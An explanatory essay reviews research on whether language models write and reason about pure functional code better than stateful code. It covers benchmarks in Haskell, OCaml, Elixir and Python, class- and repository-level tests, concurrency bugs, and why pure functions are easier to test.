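The helper `swapped` returns a new list with two items exchanged and leaves the old list unchanged. The pure version is recursive, and its input `cups` is an *accumulator*, which carries the result so far from each call to the next. For the three swaps in the table, the loop changes one list to B A C D E, then B C A D E, then E C A D B. The pure version passes along the same three orders in the same sequence, so a reader has to work through them in either version to find the final order.

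The theoretical limit applies to both versions. Each swap is a pure function from one order to another, and the final order comes from applying these functions one after another. The proof that the problem is hard doesn't involve variables or assignment. Following a chain of pure functions like this is therefore one of the hardest problems for a transformer that doesn't write down intermediate steps.

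The versions do differ in what happens to the caller's data. Suppose a program calls `shuffle(start, swaps)` and then prints `start`. With the loop, it prints E C A D B, because `start` and `cups` are aliases for the same list. With the pure version, it prints A B C D E. A model reading either program has to follow the cups, but in the stateful one it also has to know which names refer to the same list.

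The recursive version also makes explicit how far the computation has progressed. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues let their model see only the current state, that state did not always show how far a loop had run. In a loop over the letters a, b and a, the state "the letter is a" fits both the first pass and the third, because Python stores the position in the loop outside the program's named variables. The researchers had to add a count of passes to the state. `shuffle_pure` needs no such count because every call takes the remaining swaps as an input.

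Rahmani also tested CWM on nested calls of functions without side effects, which is close to a test of pure code. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of data. With numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, CWM got all 70 examples right at five calls deep. With text, it got 75% right at two calls deep and 25% at five, though it averaged 95.3% on the same functions one at a time. Independent errors at that rate would have left it at about 79% after five calls. Rahmani attributes the failures on text to the way software splits text into tokens. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but that token does not appear in the tokens for "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find them there.

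Rahmani also rewrote some programs that CWM had got wrong, breaking nested expressions into a series of assignments to temporary variables and turning some text operations into loops. This made the code look more imperative without changing its meaning. Accuracy on CruxEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. The true benefit may be smaller, because only the failed programs got a second attempt, so the score could hardly have fallen. Still, naming the intermediate values seems to have helped a little, whereas one would expect it to hurt if assignment itself were the problem.

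One sign that mutation in particular causes trouble is that CWM's mistakes with lists mainly involved programs that change a list while looping over it. If a loop goes through a, b and c and removes each item it reaches, the other items move up one place after it removes a, so the loop goes on to c and skips b, which stays in the list. People find this confusing too, and functional code would avoid it by building a new list. But only about 9% of CWM's wrong answers on CruxEval involved lists, while 73% involved text.

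A direct test of the claim would give a model the same computation in pure and impure form and compare the results. None of these experiments does that. They don't isolate aliasing either, which Armengol-Estapé and colleagues list as future work. Nearly all of the programs are self-contained, so the model can see every line that might change a value. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiments are good evidence that long computations and unfamiliar rules are hard for those models to follow in any style, but they barely measure how much difficulty shared, hidden state adds.

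## Do language models write better code in functional languages?

Two large benchmarks give seemingly opposite results on whether language models write better code in functional languages. *Perish or Flourish?* (January 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 61% of the tasks in Java but only 42% in Haskell. In *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 solved 80% of the tasks in Elixir and 40% of those in Python. Haskell and Elixir are both functional languages, so functional programming alone can't explain both results.

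### Where did GPT-5 lose marks in Haskell?

*Perish or Flourish?* gave three OpenAI models 721 tasks from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model had one attempt per task in each of four languages. One of them, Scala, is a hybrid that supports functional style but also allows mutable variables and loops. GPT-5's results were:

| | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
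|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 42.34% | 52.16% | 58.36% | 61.14% |
| Did not compile | 24.28% | 13.73% | 9.27% | 4.62% |
| Failed a test | 32.63% | 33.38% | 32.37% | 27.48% |
| Ran out of time | 0.76% | 0.72% | 0% | 6.76% |
| Pass rate among programs that compiled | 56% | 60% | 64% | 64% |

A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects it if it breaks the language's grammar or type rules. Nearly a quarter of GPT-5's Haskell programs failed to compile. Among the programs that did compile, the gap between Haskell and Java shrinks from 19 points to 8, and Scala matches Java. But this comparison may overstate how well Haskell does, because the Haskell programs that compiled may have been answers to easier tasks. Harder tasks tend to need longer programs, which have more chances for a type error.

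A program that won't compile gets the same score on the benchmark as one that returns wrong answers, though it is much less dangerous in practice because nobody can run it by mistake. The researchers switched off GPT-5's reasoning, limited its answers to 2,048 tokens and scored only its first attempt, so the scores probably understate what it could do in normal use.

Java's lead may come partly from memorisation, because models may have seen solutions to LeetCode's older public tasks in training. The researchers checked this with GPT-4o. Its pass rate in Java fell from 52.0% on tasks published before its training data ended to 32.8% on later ones, and in Scala it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In Haskell and OCaml it stayed roughly level. GPT-4o averaged 36.2% in OCaml, so it may have been about as good at OCaml as at Java on tasks it could not have memorised. If the later tasks were just harder,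 the OCaml score should have dropped too. Without the same check on GPT-5, it's unclear how much of Java's lead with that model would remain on newer tasks.

LeetCode also supplies no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so the researchers translated the Python version. The models therefore received tasks structured for Python.

### Did the models write functional code at all?

*Perish or Flourish?* reports that 94% of GPT-5's Scala answers contained "imperative patterns", as did 88% of its Haskell answers and 80% of its OCaml answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88%, 63% and 42%. The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly rely on imperative shortcuts to pass the tests. If they are right, the benchmark is a poor measure of how well models write functional code, because the models mostly didn't write it.

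But the researchers found these patterns by searching for keywords, and the keywords for Haskell included let-bindings and heavy use of `if`. Here is a Haskell function with both:

```haskell
finalPrice order =
  let net = unitPrice order * quantity order
      tax = net * 0.2
  in  if exempt order then net else net + tax
```

The function is pure. The `let` names two values that never change, and the `if` chooses between two results. One of the researchers' examples of good functional Haskell also contains a let-binding. The 88% is therefore almost no evidence about mutable state.

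The search was better targeted in OCaml, where it looked for mutable references and assignments, and in Scala, where it looked for mutable variables, mutable collections and loops. These involve changing state, but often only inside one function. In one OCaml answer that the researchers print, the function creates a table, fills it with nested loops and returns the last cell. The function is still pure, like Bright's loop with a local running total. A count of loops therefore doesn't measure how often models write functions that change something outside themselves.

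The prompt also didn't ask for a functional style, only for a correct program in the given language that passed all the tests. When a second prompt asked GPT-5 to revise its answers in an idiomatic functional style, the share of correct OCaml programs that satisfied the style checkers rose from 44% to 87%. The share rose less in Haskell (45% to 58%) and Scala (57% to 62%). Many of the checkers' warnings are about trivia such as redundant parentheses, so these figures don't measure purity, but they do suggest that GPT-5 can change its style when asked.

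Models can also use functional techniques where the task rules them out. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), Zhang, Pientka and Si found that GPT-4o used higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs, in an assignment that banned them. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which asked for imperative programs with proofs, GPT-5's success rate fell from 75.1% to 51.9% once a judge rejected functional computations in imperative wrappers. Models' habits seem to depend on the language and the task, rather than reflect a general preference for imperative code.

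None of this compares the two styles within one language under ordinary tests. *Perish or Flourish?* comes closest, in another part of its repair experiment, which used two prompts to have GPT-5 revise its code. The first was a request for a better, more functional version, and the second added feedback from style checkers and detailed rules for functional code. After the first prompt, GPT-5 had 301 correct programs in Haskell, 396 in OCaml and 431 in Scala. After the second, it had 295, 391 and 433, so pushing harder for functional style made hardly any difference to correctness. But both prompts included some request for functional style, and there was no prompt for imperative code.

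### Why did Elixir score twice as high as Python?

Chou and colleagues had models write almost the whole of AutoCodeBench, which contains 3,920 tasks spread evenly over 20 languages. A model turned a snippet of real code into a complete solution and wrote inputs to test it. The researchers ran the solution on those inputs to obtain the correct outputs, and then a model wrote a task description to match. They used this method directly for only six languages, including Python and Java. For the other 14, they took spare tasks from the first six and translated them. The scores of Claude Opus 4, with reasoning on, include:

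| Language | Source of the tasks | Full benchmark | Lite version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir | Python | 80.3% | 65.6% |
| C# | Java | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| Racket | Python | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Ruby | Python | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| Scala | Java | 50.3% | 60.8% |
| Python | (original) | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Average of all 20 | | 52.4% | 64.5% |

Newer models show the same pattern on the full version. In the 2026 edition of the paper, Chou and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 86.9% in Elixir and 42.3% in Python, while GPT-5 scored 84.3% in Elixir and 44.4% in Python.

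Dashbit starts from these scores to argue for Elixir's immutable data. But the tasks are self-contained, so a solution usually shares little state with distant code. Even if models are better at Elixir, immutability is an odd explanation for their success on tasks like these.

The scores may also reflect easier tasks. To remove trivial tasks, Chou and colleagues had a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each task ten times, and discarded it only if all ten attempts succeeded. Suppose this model solves an easy task 99% of the time in Python. The chance of ten successes in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the task will probably be discarded. If unfamiliar syntax makes the model fail the same task 20% of the time in Elixir, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the task will probably stay. They say this filtering inflated the scores in less common languages. An Elixir user called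 artem made the same point on the language's forum.

Python may also have more faulty tasks. In the 2025 paper, 37% of the Python tasks were not solved by any of the 30 or so models, compared with only 2.5% of the Elixir tasks. Some of the unsolved tasks are presumably hard, but others may have an incomplete description or a wrong test. According to the blog post *AutoCodeBench: When LLMs Generate Code Benchmarks* (2026), a human check of tasks in six languages, including Python but not Elixir, put their accuracy at 87.6%.

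A rough calculation shows that differences between the tasks could account for most of the 40-point gap between Python and Elixir. The filter removed 25.1% of the Python tasks. If Claude Opus 4 would have passed all of them, putting them back would raise its Python score from 40% to 55%. If every task that no model solved was faulty, leaving those out as well would raise the score to 76%, compared with 82% for Elixir, assuming that the filter removed no Elixir tasks. These assumptions are extreme, and the human check suggests that far fewer tasks were faulty.

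There is some evidence that Elixir's lead is real. The researchers also translated Python tasks into Racket, Ruby, Julia, R and Swift, and used the same filter on them. Claude Opus 4 scored between 50% and 69% in those languages, well below its 80% in Elixir. Its second-best score of the six was in Racket, the other language usually classed as functional. But o4-mini scored 82% in Elixir and only 45% in Racket, which was below its average. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a tiny model that averaged 10% over all the languages, scored 35% in Elixir. It seems more likely that the Elixir tasks were easy than that such a small model was unusually good at Elixir.

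Elixir drops to about the average in the Lite version, but this does not settle whether its lead came from easy tasks. Chou and colleagues built Lite by removing tasks that fewer than two models had solved and then choosing those with the fewest successes from the rest. If models were better at Elixir, more of them would have solved the Elixir tasks, and the selection would have removed those tasks. It would therefore have erased much of a real advantage as well as a false one. The selection also cut the Elixir tasks from 198 to 61, few enough that the 9-point difference between Elixir and Python could be due to chance.

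Scala's results are the clearest sign that being functional is not enough for a language to score well. Scala scored slightly below the average in both versions of the benchmark, even though its tasks had also been translated and passed through the same filter. C# and Kotlin, whose tasks came from Java as Scala's did, scored 75% and 73% on the full benchmark, and programmers mostly use both in an imperative or object-oriented style.

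### What happens when every language gets the same tasks?

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, avoided the problem of unequal tasks. They gave 24 models identical problems from programming contests in 12 languages. Every program had to read its input as text and print its answer, so one set of tests worked for all the languages. The contests took place between February and May 2025, and the scores are averages over ten runs:

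| Model | Python | Java | Kotlin | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.3% |

All three models did worse in Scala than in the other three languages, but the gap between Scala and Java ranged from about 5 points to 16. Because the gap varies so much, it probably depends on how each company trained its model as well as on the language. Scala is also the only one of the 12 languages with a strong functional tradition, and a Scala program can be as imperative as a Java one. So although *Multi-LCB* compares languages fairly, it is a weak test of functional programming.

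Zhang and colleagues looked for a fair test of a different kind, using tasks that teachers had written for a functional language. They gave nine models ten OCaml assignments, with 53 tasks in total, from a second-year course at McGill University. To earn the top grade, "Mastery", a solution had to pass every test and also respect the instructions, such as a ban on certain library functions. The best three models reached it on about 70% of the tasks:

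| Model | Mastery | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8% | 67.9% |

These scores are below the 90% or more that top models reach on simple Python benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding much from this comparison, because they graded more strictly and the models had to answer a whole assignment at once.

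Comparing GPT-4o's results on two sets of OCaml tasks is more revealing. It reached Mastery on 70% of the OCaml homework but passed 36% of the OCaml tasks in *Perish or Flourish?*, and its programs failed to compile about half as often on the homework. The homework may be easier, and it dates from 2022, so similar exercises may have been in the training data. Still, the choice of tasks changed GPT-4o's OCaml score by 34 points, about twice the gap between its Haskell and Java scores in *Perish or Flourish?*.

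### Is the problem too little training data?

The usual explanation for weak results in functional languages is that models have less code to learn from. CodeNet, a public collection of programs, has 3.2 million samples in Python and 10,800 in Julia, according to *Selective Left-Shift* (2026). For *FPMoE*, Pham, Lang and Le-Cong (2026) gathered about a billion tokens of Haskell and OCaml from public sources, and they say that Python collections are orders of magnitude larger.

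If this explanation is right, models should also be weak in rare imperative languages, and they are. *Agnostics* (2025) lists Fortran and Julia, neither of them mainly functional, among the languages in which models are much weaker than in Python or JavaScript. In an extreme case from *Multi-LCB*, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64% in Python, 11% in JavaScript, 6% in Scala and 3% in Rust. JavaScript is neither rare nor especially functional, so a model can be bad at a language for reasons other than purity or the total amount of code written in it. The developers' choice of training data for the model also matters.

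If data is the bottleneck, more training on functional code ought to help. Pham and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model, and tested it on the tasks from *Perish or Flourish?* (which Lang and Le-Cong had also worked on):

| Version of the model | Haskell | OCaml | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90% | 2.08% | 12.62% |
| Extra training in one language | 3.36% | 3.19% | 11.65% |
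| Extra training in all three | 4.46% | 0.97% | 11.10% |
| FPMoE | 11.00% | 12.34% | 21.08% |

Ordinary extra training had almost no effect, and it made the model slightly worse in Haskell and Scala. Pham and colleagues propose a design called FPMoE, which has a specialist part for each language and a shared part trained on all three. For each token, the model uses two of the specialists plus the shared part. FPMoE did far better when trained on the same code, so they argue that more data alone is unlikely to close the gap.

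That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The models were tiny and made only one pass through the training code, which came from ordinary repositories rather than solved problems. When Chou and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on correct solutions to problems in 20 languages, its average score rose from 35.8% to 41.9%. Pham and colleagues also point out that large models trained on far more code still show imperative patterns in most of their answers, but this claim appears to rely on the same questionable keyword search. *Agnostics* instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program checks its output. The same problems work for nearly any language, so nobody has to collect examples in each one.

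Pham and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than GPT-5. It passed 73% of the tasks in OCaml but only 41% in Scala and 40% in Haskell. Models usually score highest in Scala of the three, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its larger share of the training code, but that doesn't explain this result. Neither does a preference for imperative languages, because Scala allows mutable variables just as OCaml does. Surprisingly, Opus 4.6 also did worse in Scala than GPT-5 without reasoning, which scored 58%. Something in the test setup, such as the format the tests expected, may be responsible.

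The design of a language may matter as well, judging by the compilation failures in *Perish or Flourish?*. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the share of OCaml programs that didn't compile fell from 43% to 14%, while the share for Haskell only fell from 26% to 24%. Both languages are rare, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the difference. Haskell's types are unusually strict about side effects. A function that reads a file has a different type from one that only computes a value, and the compiler rejects code that mixes the two carelessly. That could be part of the reason, although LeetCode solutions have little need for side effects. Elixir and Racket check much less before a program runs, so a benchmark would record a type error as a failed test rather than a compilation failure, or miss it if no test reached that line.

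### What changes when the model can see the errors?

A coding agent can compile its program, read the error message and try again, so it could fix many of the failures that held GPT-5 back in Haskell. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models repair students' faulty OCaml programs. Given the compiler's message, GPT-4o perfectly repaired 81% of the syntax errors and 76% of the type errors. For programs that compiled but gave wrong answers, it received the homework question but no message, and repaired 67%.

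Feedback helps across languages too. DeepSeek-V3 raised its average score on AutoCodeBench from 48.1% to 59.7% after three rounds of error messages. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) tried a more elaborate version with GPT-5 in Idris, a rare functional language with an even more demanding type system than Haskell's. GPT-5 sorted its past errors into categories and wrote a manual on avoiding them. It repeated fewer mistakes when it consulted the manual while solving new problems. The gains in *Perish or Flourish?* were much smaller. GPT-5 got 8 more Haskell programs right out of 721 after receiving feedback and instructions, but it had only one chance to revise, and many of the instructions were about style.

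By 2026, the choice of language affected time and cost more than success, at least on small tasks. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Code build a simplified version of Git, a tool that records changes to files, in 13 languages, including Haskell and OCaml. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, while statically typed languages, which check types before a program runs, took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long and cost correspondingly more. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that the test used 600 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and that Endoh helps to develop Ruby. The slower group includes imperative languages such as Rust, so the extra time and cost are not specific to functional programming. The test also covered only one small program, which is a narrow basis for ranking languages.

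*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) controlled more carefully for problem difficulty. It tested five recent models as agents in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The paper reports that agents are now very effective in a variety of languages, but that the number of tokens they use differs starkly and consistently between languages. Some tokens are wasted on repeated attempts that do not compile in languages the model knows less well. Agents also revised solutions that already passed, planned their work in code comments and distrusted the tests they were given.

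## Do language models do worse on large stateful systems, and is state the reason?

The benchmarks in the last section mostly test short, self-contained programs, while programmers' complaints about state usually concern larger systems. Models up to about 2025 scored much lower on code that depends on other code. Mutable state is one of several possible reasons, but experiments so far have not isolated its effect.

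### What happens when a function depends on other code?

Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this early on with ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 Python *classes*. A class bundles stored values, called *fields*, with the functions that use them, called *methods*. One of the classes is a vending machine whose fields hold the stock and the money inserted. A test inserts a coin, buys one of ten Cokes, adds ten more and checks that the machine holds 19, so the right answer depends on every earlier step.

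GPT-4 solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval. On ClassEval it got 62.5% of the methods right, and only 37.0% of the whole classes.

State is an obvious possible reason that models do worse on ClassEval than on HumanEval, because 65.5% of ClassEval's methods use fields (stored values) and none of HumanEval's functions do. But Du, Liu and colleagues found some evidence against this when they counted how many of the fields and method calls in a correct solution also appeared in the models' code. All 11 models included a larger share of the fields than of the calls to other methods. This count doesn't show whether the code changed the fields correctly.

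Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, took 230 Python functions and 230 Java functions from real projects and grouped them by the code they depend on. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had these pass@1 scores in five of the six groups:

| The function depends on | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in features only | 52.3% | 61.8% |
| The standard library | 15.4% | 71.6% |
| Other code in its class | 8.7% | 22.4% |
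| Other code in its file | 21.0% | 0% |
| Other files in the project | 9.6% | 16.1% |

The Java score of 0% comes from at most six tasks. The first two groups count as "standalone". Overall, ChatGPT solved 36% of standalone functions and 15% of the rest in Python, and 65% and 20% in Java. Most functions in real projects are not standalone. *DevEval* (2024) found that 73.8% of the functions in 500 projects depend on other code.

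However, a standalone function isn't necessarily pure. A Python function that starts another program through the standard library counts as standalone despite its side effect, and a pure function isn't standalone if it calls a pure helper in another file. ChatGPT's prompts also left out some of the surrounding code, and a model can't be expected to correctly call a helper it hasn't seen, whether or not the helper is pure.

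### Do the methods of a class fail to fit together?

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ClassEval-Pro*, repeated the test with newer models and 300 larger classes. They made the tasks by merging classes from recent projects, for instance one that builds database queries and one that holds a game player's inventory. When the models wrote each class in one go, Qwen3-480B did best, with 84.2% of the methods right and 45.6% of the classes. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.7% of the classes right and GPT-5.1 only 27.9%. (GPT-5.1 even came below the small Qwen3-30B, at 40.5%, so something in the set-up may have held it back.)

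The researchers conclude that models can write the individual methods but have trouble coordinating them, including keeping shared state consistent. The gap between the two scores is poor evidence for this. The classes have about nine methods on average. If a model gets each method right 84.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all nine right 0.842⁹, or 21%, of the time. The actual score was more than twice that. A class gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so a gap of this size can arise without any coordination problem.

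Chen, Xie and colleagues had three annotators classify the failures in 500 classes where some methods worked. They attributed 56.2% to faulty logic and 38.0% to dependency errors, such as a wrong field name or a changed list of inputs. Only 2.6% were integration errors, where methods that looked fine individually didn't work together.

None of these categories is specific to mutable state, but the printed examples give some idea of whether state caused the errors. In one, the model's code didn't handle offline users, and in another it raised the wrong type of error. Both mistakes could occur in a pure function. In a third, the class stored a session's ID as `_session_id` but a method tried to read `session_id`, which would fail even if the ID never changed.

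One example does involve a hidden input. A method was supposed to read the name of the current database table from a field, but the model made the table an extra input instead. Many functional programmers would prefer the model's version, but it broke the code that called the method.

*ClassEval-Pro* also comes close to a controlled test of missing context. In one condition, the models wrote each method from the outline of the class without seeing the code of the other methods. Qwen3-480B's score on whole classes fell from 45.6% to 13.5%, and Gemini's fell from 44.7% to 1.3%. The other three models did worse too. The tasks and the amount of state were the same, but the models could see less of the class as they wrote. Some of the drop may come from assembling the pieces, since the models also wrote the import statements separately. Still, missing context can lower scores so much that a low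 score on a stateful system is weak evidence about the effect of state unless the model could see the relevant code.

### Why are real classes so much harder?

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, gave seven models, including GPT-5, the outlines of 400 classes from real Python projects. The models' code passed between 25% and 34% of the tests. On ClassEval's hand-made classes, the same models passed 84% to 89%. (These are shares of individual tests, so they are not comparable with pass@1.)

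An outline can leave out a function that the model needs. In one example from the paper, a class adds a "subdomain" label to a request that arrives at a website. One of its methods finds the site's address by calling `get_domain`, a function defined elsewhere. The outline describes what the method returns but doesn't mention `get_domain`, so a model would have to guess that it exists. The class also has a side effect, changing the request object it receives, but this is easier to get right because the class's description mentions it.

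Rahman and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap:

- **Links to other code.** The gap was about as large for classes with few links to other code as for classes with many, so such links are probably not the main cause.
- **Length.** The number of lines had only a small effect.
- **Memory of public code.** Scores were nearly the same for classes published before and after the models' training data ended.
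- **Documentation.** Complete descriptions of the methods raised scores by 1 to 3 percentage points at most, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

The last result seems to rule out unclear requirements, but I would not lean on it.

An automatic tool generated the tests from the original classes, and some tests check details that a description may never mention, such as the exact type of an object. A sensible class could fail those tests no matter how well the methods were documented. The researchers also could not measure the overall effect of missing context, because none of the models could see the rest of the project.

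*CoderEval* gives a rough estimate of how much wording affects scores. When engineers rewrote its function descriptions, ChatGPT's score rose from 21% to 27% in Python and fell from 35% to 27% in Java. Those changes are much smaller than the gaps of 20 and 45 points between standalone functions and the rest.

### How do agents cope with whole repositories?

Chen, Xie and colleagues report that coding agents succeed on over 75% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. That is far above the best score on their own classes. This suggests that size and shared state are not decisive, because if they were, whole repositories should be the hardest.

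The experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt is more telling, because three of its six code bases were private and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can't have seen them in training. The systems had between 26,000 and 137,000 lines, and the agent passed over 91% of the hidden tests overall. One of the stateful tasks involved a program that launches computing jobs. The agent had to make it record which stage of a failed launch had gone wrong, even when several layers of error handling passed the failure along, without changing the records of successful launches.

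This doesn't mean that a repository is easier than a class, because the agents could search the code and run it, whereas the models in *ClassEval-Pro* had to write a whole class without running anything. Trivedi and Schmitt also wrote their task descriptions carefully and dropped or rewrote tasks that failed their checks. Still, a capable agent can evidently succeed at tasks in a large stateful system. Models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the gap has probably narrowed further. The class-level scores stop at GPT-5.1, so they don't show by how much.

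Agents have more trouble when a task involves most of a program. They scored poorly on *RepoMod-Bench* translations of more than 50,000 lines, yet several of the systems in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment were larger than that. So the amount of code that a task touches probably matters more than the size of the system. In *Refactoring to understand and "vibe coding"*, Goedecke gives a similar opinion from practice, that projects built entirely by AI eventually reach a size where nobody can add features, and that a modular design delays this.

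### Could training explain the gap?

Models get better at programming partly through training on tasks that software can check automatically. For a pure function, the check can be a list of inputs and expected outputs. For a change to a repository, somebody has to get the project running, with the right libraries and perhaps a database, then find tests that cover the change. Yu and colleagues note that many open-source projects are difficult to build and run, and Rahman and colleagues considered doing so infeasible for the hundreds of projects they drew on. Models may therefore have been trained much more on self-contained functions.

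Comparing repositories that all contain plenty of state but differ in how well training covers them helps separate this explanation from state. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,132 real issues in eight languages and tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7. The agents did well in Python, less well in Java, and poorly in C, Rust and Go. The best result in Rust was about 12%. Programmers use mutable state in all of these languages, and Rust's compiler restricts changes to aliased data, which is data with more than one name. If aliasing were the main problem, Rust should have been one of the easier languages.

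Models' greater practice in Python would explain the pattern better than statefulness would, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the issues differed between languages and Rust's strict compiler makes it hard in other ways. The same team has released 4,723 repository tasks packaged for training models. If lack of practice is a large part of the problem, training on such tasks should narrow the gap even if the code stays just as stateful.

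The need for automatic checks also limits what the benchmarks include. Du, Liu and colleagues left out networking, graphical interfaces and programs that do several things at once, partly because such code is hard to test. Yu and colleagues excluded functions that refer to ten or more outside elements. The benchmarks therefore largely omit the code with the most shared state, where the gap could be larger than the one measured.

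### Does cleaning up the code first help?

The clearest way to find the cause is to keep the task fixed and change the code. Trivedi and Schmitt did this for tidiness and found that it made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's success. In one pair, a code checker gave 94 warnings for the tidy version and 2,825 for the messy one, while the number of lines differed by only 6%. So untidiness, at roughly constant size, isn't what makes the model fail, though shared mutable state still could be.

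In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, five mid-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, but the quality score only weakly predicted which programs they would break. Simple prediction rules based on the score, program length and the model's own uncertainty reached 0.54 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The quality score contributed most to those predictions. Length contributed little, but the researchers had chosen programs of similar length, so it had little chance to matter.

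A team might also ask an agent to clean up the code. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B *refactor* 24,620 programs, or improve their structure without changing what they do. The agent worked on each program twice, once using its own judgement and once with reports from CodeScene's quality tool. An attempt succeeded if the program's quality score rose and it still passed its tests, which the agent couldn't see.

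The reports raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language, but lowered it on the worst code, where they led the agent to make bigger changes that broke the program more often. The score below which the reports stopped helping ranged from 4.9 out of 10 in C++ to 7.1 in Python. The Python figure is weak evidence about very bad code, since only ten of the 5,000 Python programs scored below 6. For this fairly small model, the code most in need of refactoring was also the riskiest to refactor. Hagatulah and colleagues did not test whether an agent would do better on later tasks in the cleaned-up code. (Borg works for CodeScene.)

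Joe Marshall writes about refactoring towards functional style in *The Functional Refactoring Pass* (Abstract Heresies). He believes functional code is easier for a language model to reason about, but says he hasn't proven it and calls his account "an anecdote, not a data point, yet". He also concedes that many people find heavily functional code hard to read.

### Which errors can only come from shared state?

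Most of the errors above could happen with or without mutable state, but some bugs in *concurrent* programs, which do several things at overlapping times, require it. Suppose two customers use the `transfer` function from the first section at the same moment, one moving 30 and the other 20 out of an account that holds 100. If both calls read the balance before either writes it, one writes 70 and the other writes 80. The later write sets the final balance, which should have been 50. Pure functions can't cause this kind of bug, called a *race condition*, because they don't write to anything shared.

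Ordinary tests often miss such bugs, since the two calls may overlap only once in thousands of runs. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) instead used a *model checker*, a tool that works through the possible orders of events up to a set limit. They had 23 language models write Java programs for 115 concurrency problems. The checker looked for race conditions, *deadlocks* (parts of a program waiting for each other forever) and several other faults. The researchers inspected its reports by hand and found that 92% were correct.

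So models do make mistakes of this kind, but *CONCUR* can't show that shared state makes a task hard, because it has no matching problems without concurrency and no versions that avoid shared data. Its checker looks for faults such as races and crashes rather than for the right answer, so a program could pass without solving the problem. *CONCUR* also leaves out database and user-interface problems, where concurrency bugs matter a great deal in practice.

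*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) breaks down the bugs in Java code written by models by type. Concurrency accounted for 9.81% of Claude Sonnet 4's bugs, a comparatively high share. GPT-4o's largest category, at 48.15% of its bugs, was control flow, which is the order in which a program runs its instructions and the conditions for running them. These are shares of all bugs, so they depend on how many of the tasks involved concurrency. A model that rarely writes concurrent code will have few concurrency bugs even if it gets most of that code wrong.

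## Why are pure functions easier to test?

Stateful code is often hard to test because the tester doesn't fully control what happens. Race conditions are an extreme case of this. Much of what the code does may also never appear in a return value.

Any test has to set up a situation, run the code, observe what happened and judge whether it was right:

| | Pure function | Stateful code |
|---|---|---|
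| Set up | Choose the arguments | Choose the arguments, and also arrange the stored data, the clock and the network responses |
| Run | Make one call | Make several calls in a chosen order |
| Observe | Read the return value | Read the return value and look for changes to data, files and outgoing messages |
| Judge | An oracle for the value | An oracle for the value and for every change |

You can test `transfer_pure` by passing in three numbers and checking the two it returns. To test `transfer`, you have to create some accounts, call the function, and check that both balances are right and no other account changed. That takes only a few more lines, but if the accounts are in a database, the test also has to start the database, fill it, and clean up so that leftover data doesn't affect the next test. Judging whether the result is right may be just as hard in both styles. For example, a tax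 calculation has to follow the tax rules however the programmer wrote it.

choutos (2026), in *Stop Reading AI-Generated Code. Start Verifying It*, goes further and argues that a tester can check a pure function exhaustively but not a function with side effects. This is true only of some small functions. If the three inputs of `transfer_pure` are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are about a million combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. If they are 64-bit numbers, there are 2¹⁹² combinations, which is far too many. A tester can also exhaust a stateful program if it has few enough states.

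### How many orders of calls are there?

Suppose a bank object has five operations: open an account, close one, deposit, withdraw and transfer. Each result may depend on all the earlier calls, so the tester has to consider whole sequences of calls. With five choices for each call, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible sequences of ten calls. If each call also names one of three accounts, there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion.

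These numbers overstate the difficulty, because many sequences lead to the same balances and a bug may need only a few calls. If a bug appears whenever three particular operations come in a row, a random sequence of ten calls has about a 6% chance of triggering it, and 100 such sequences have a better than 99% chance. But if the three calls must also name the same account, and the test picks accounts at random from 1,000, the chance over 100 sequences is about six in a million. Testing with a handful of accounts is therefore often better than testing with a realistic number.

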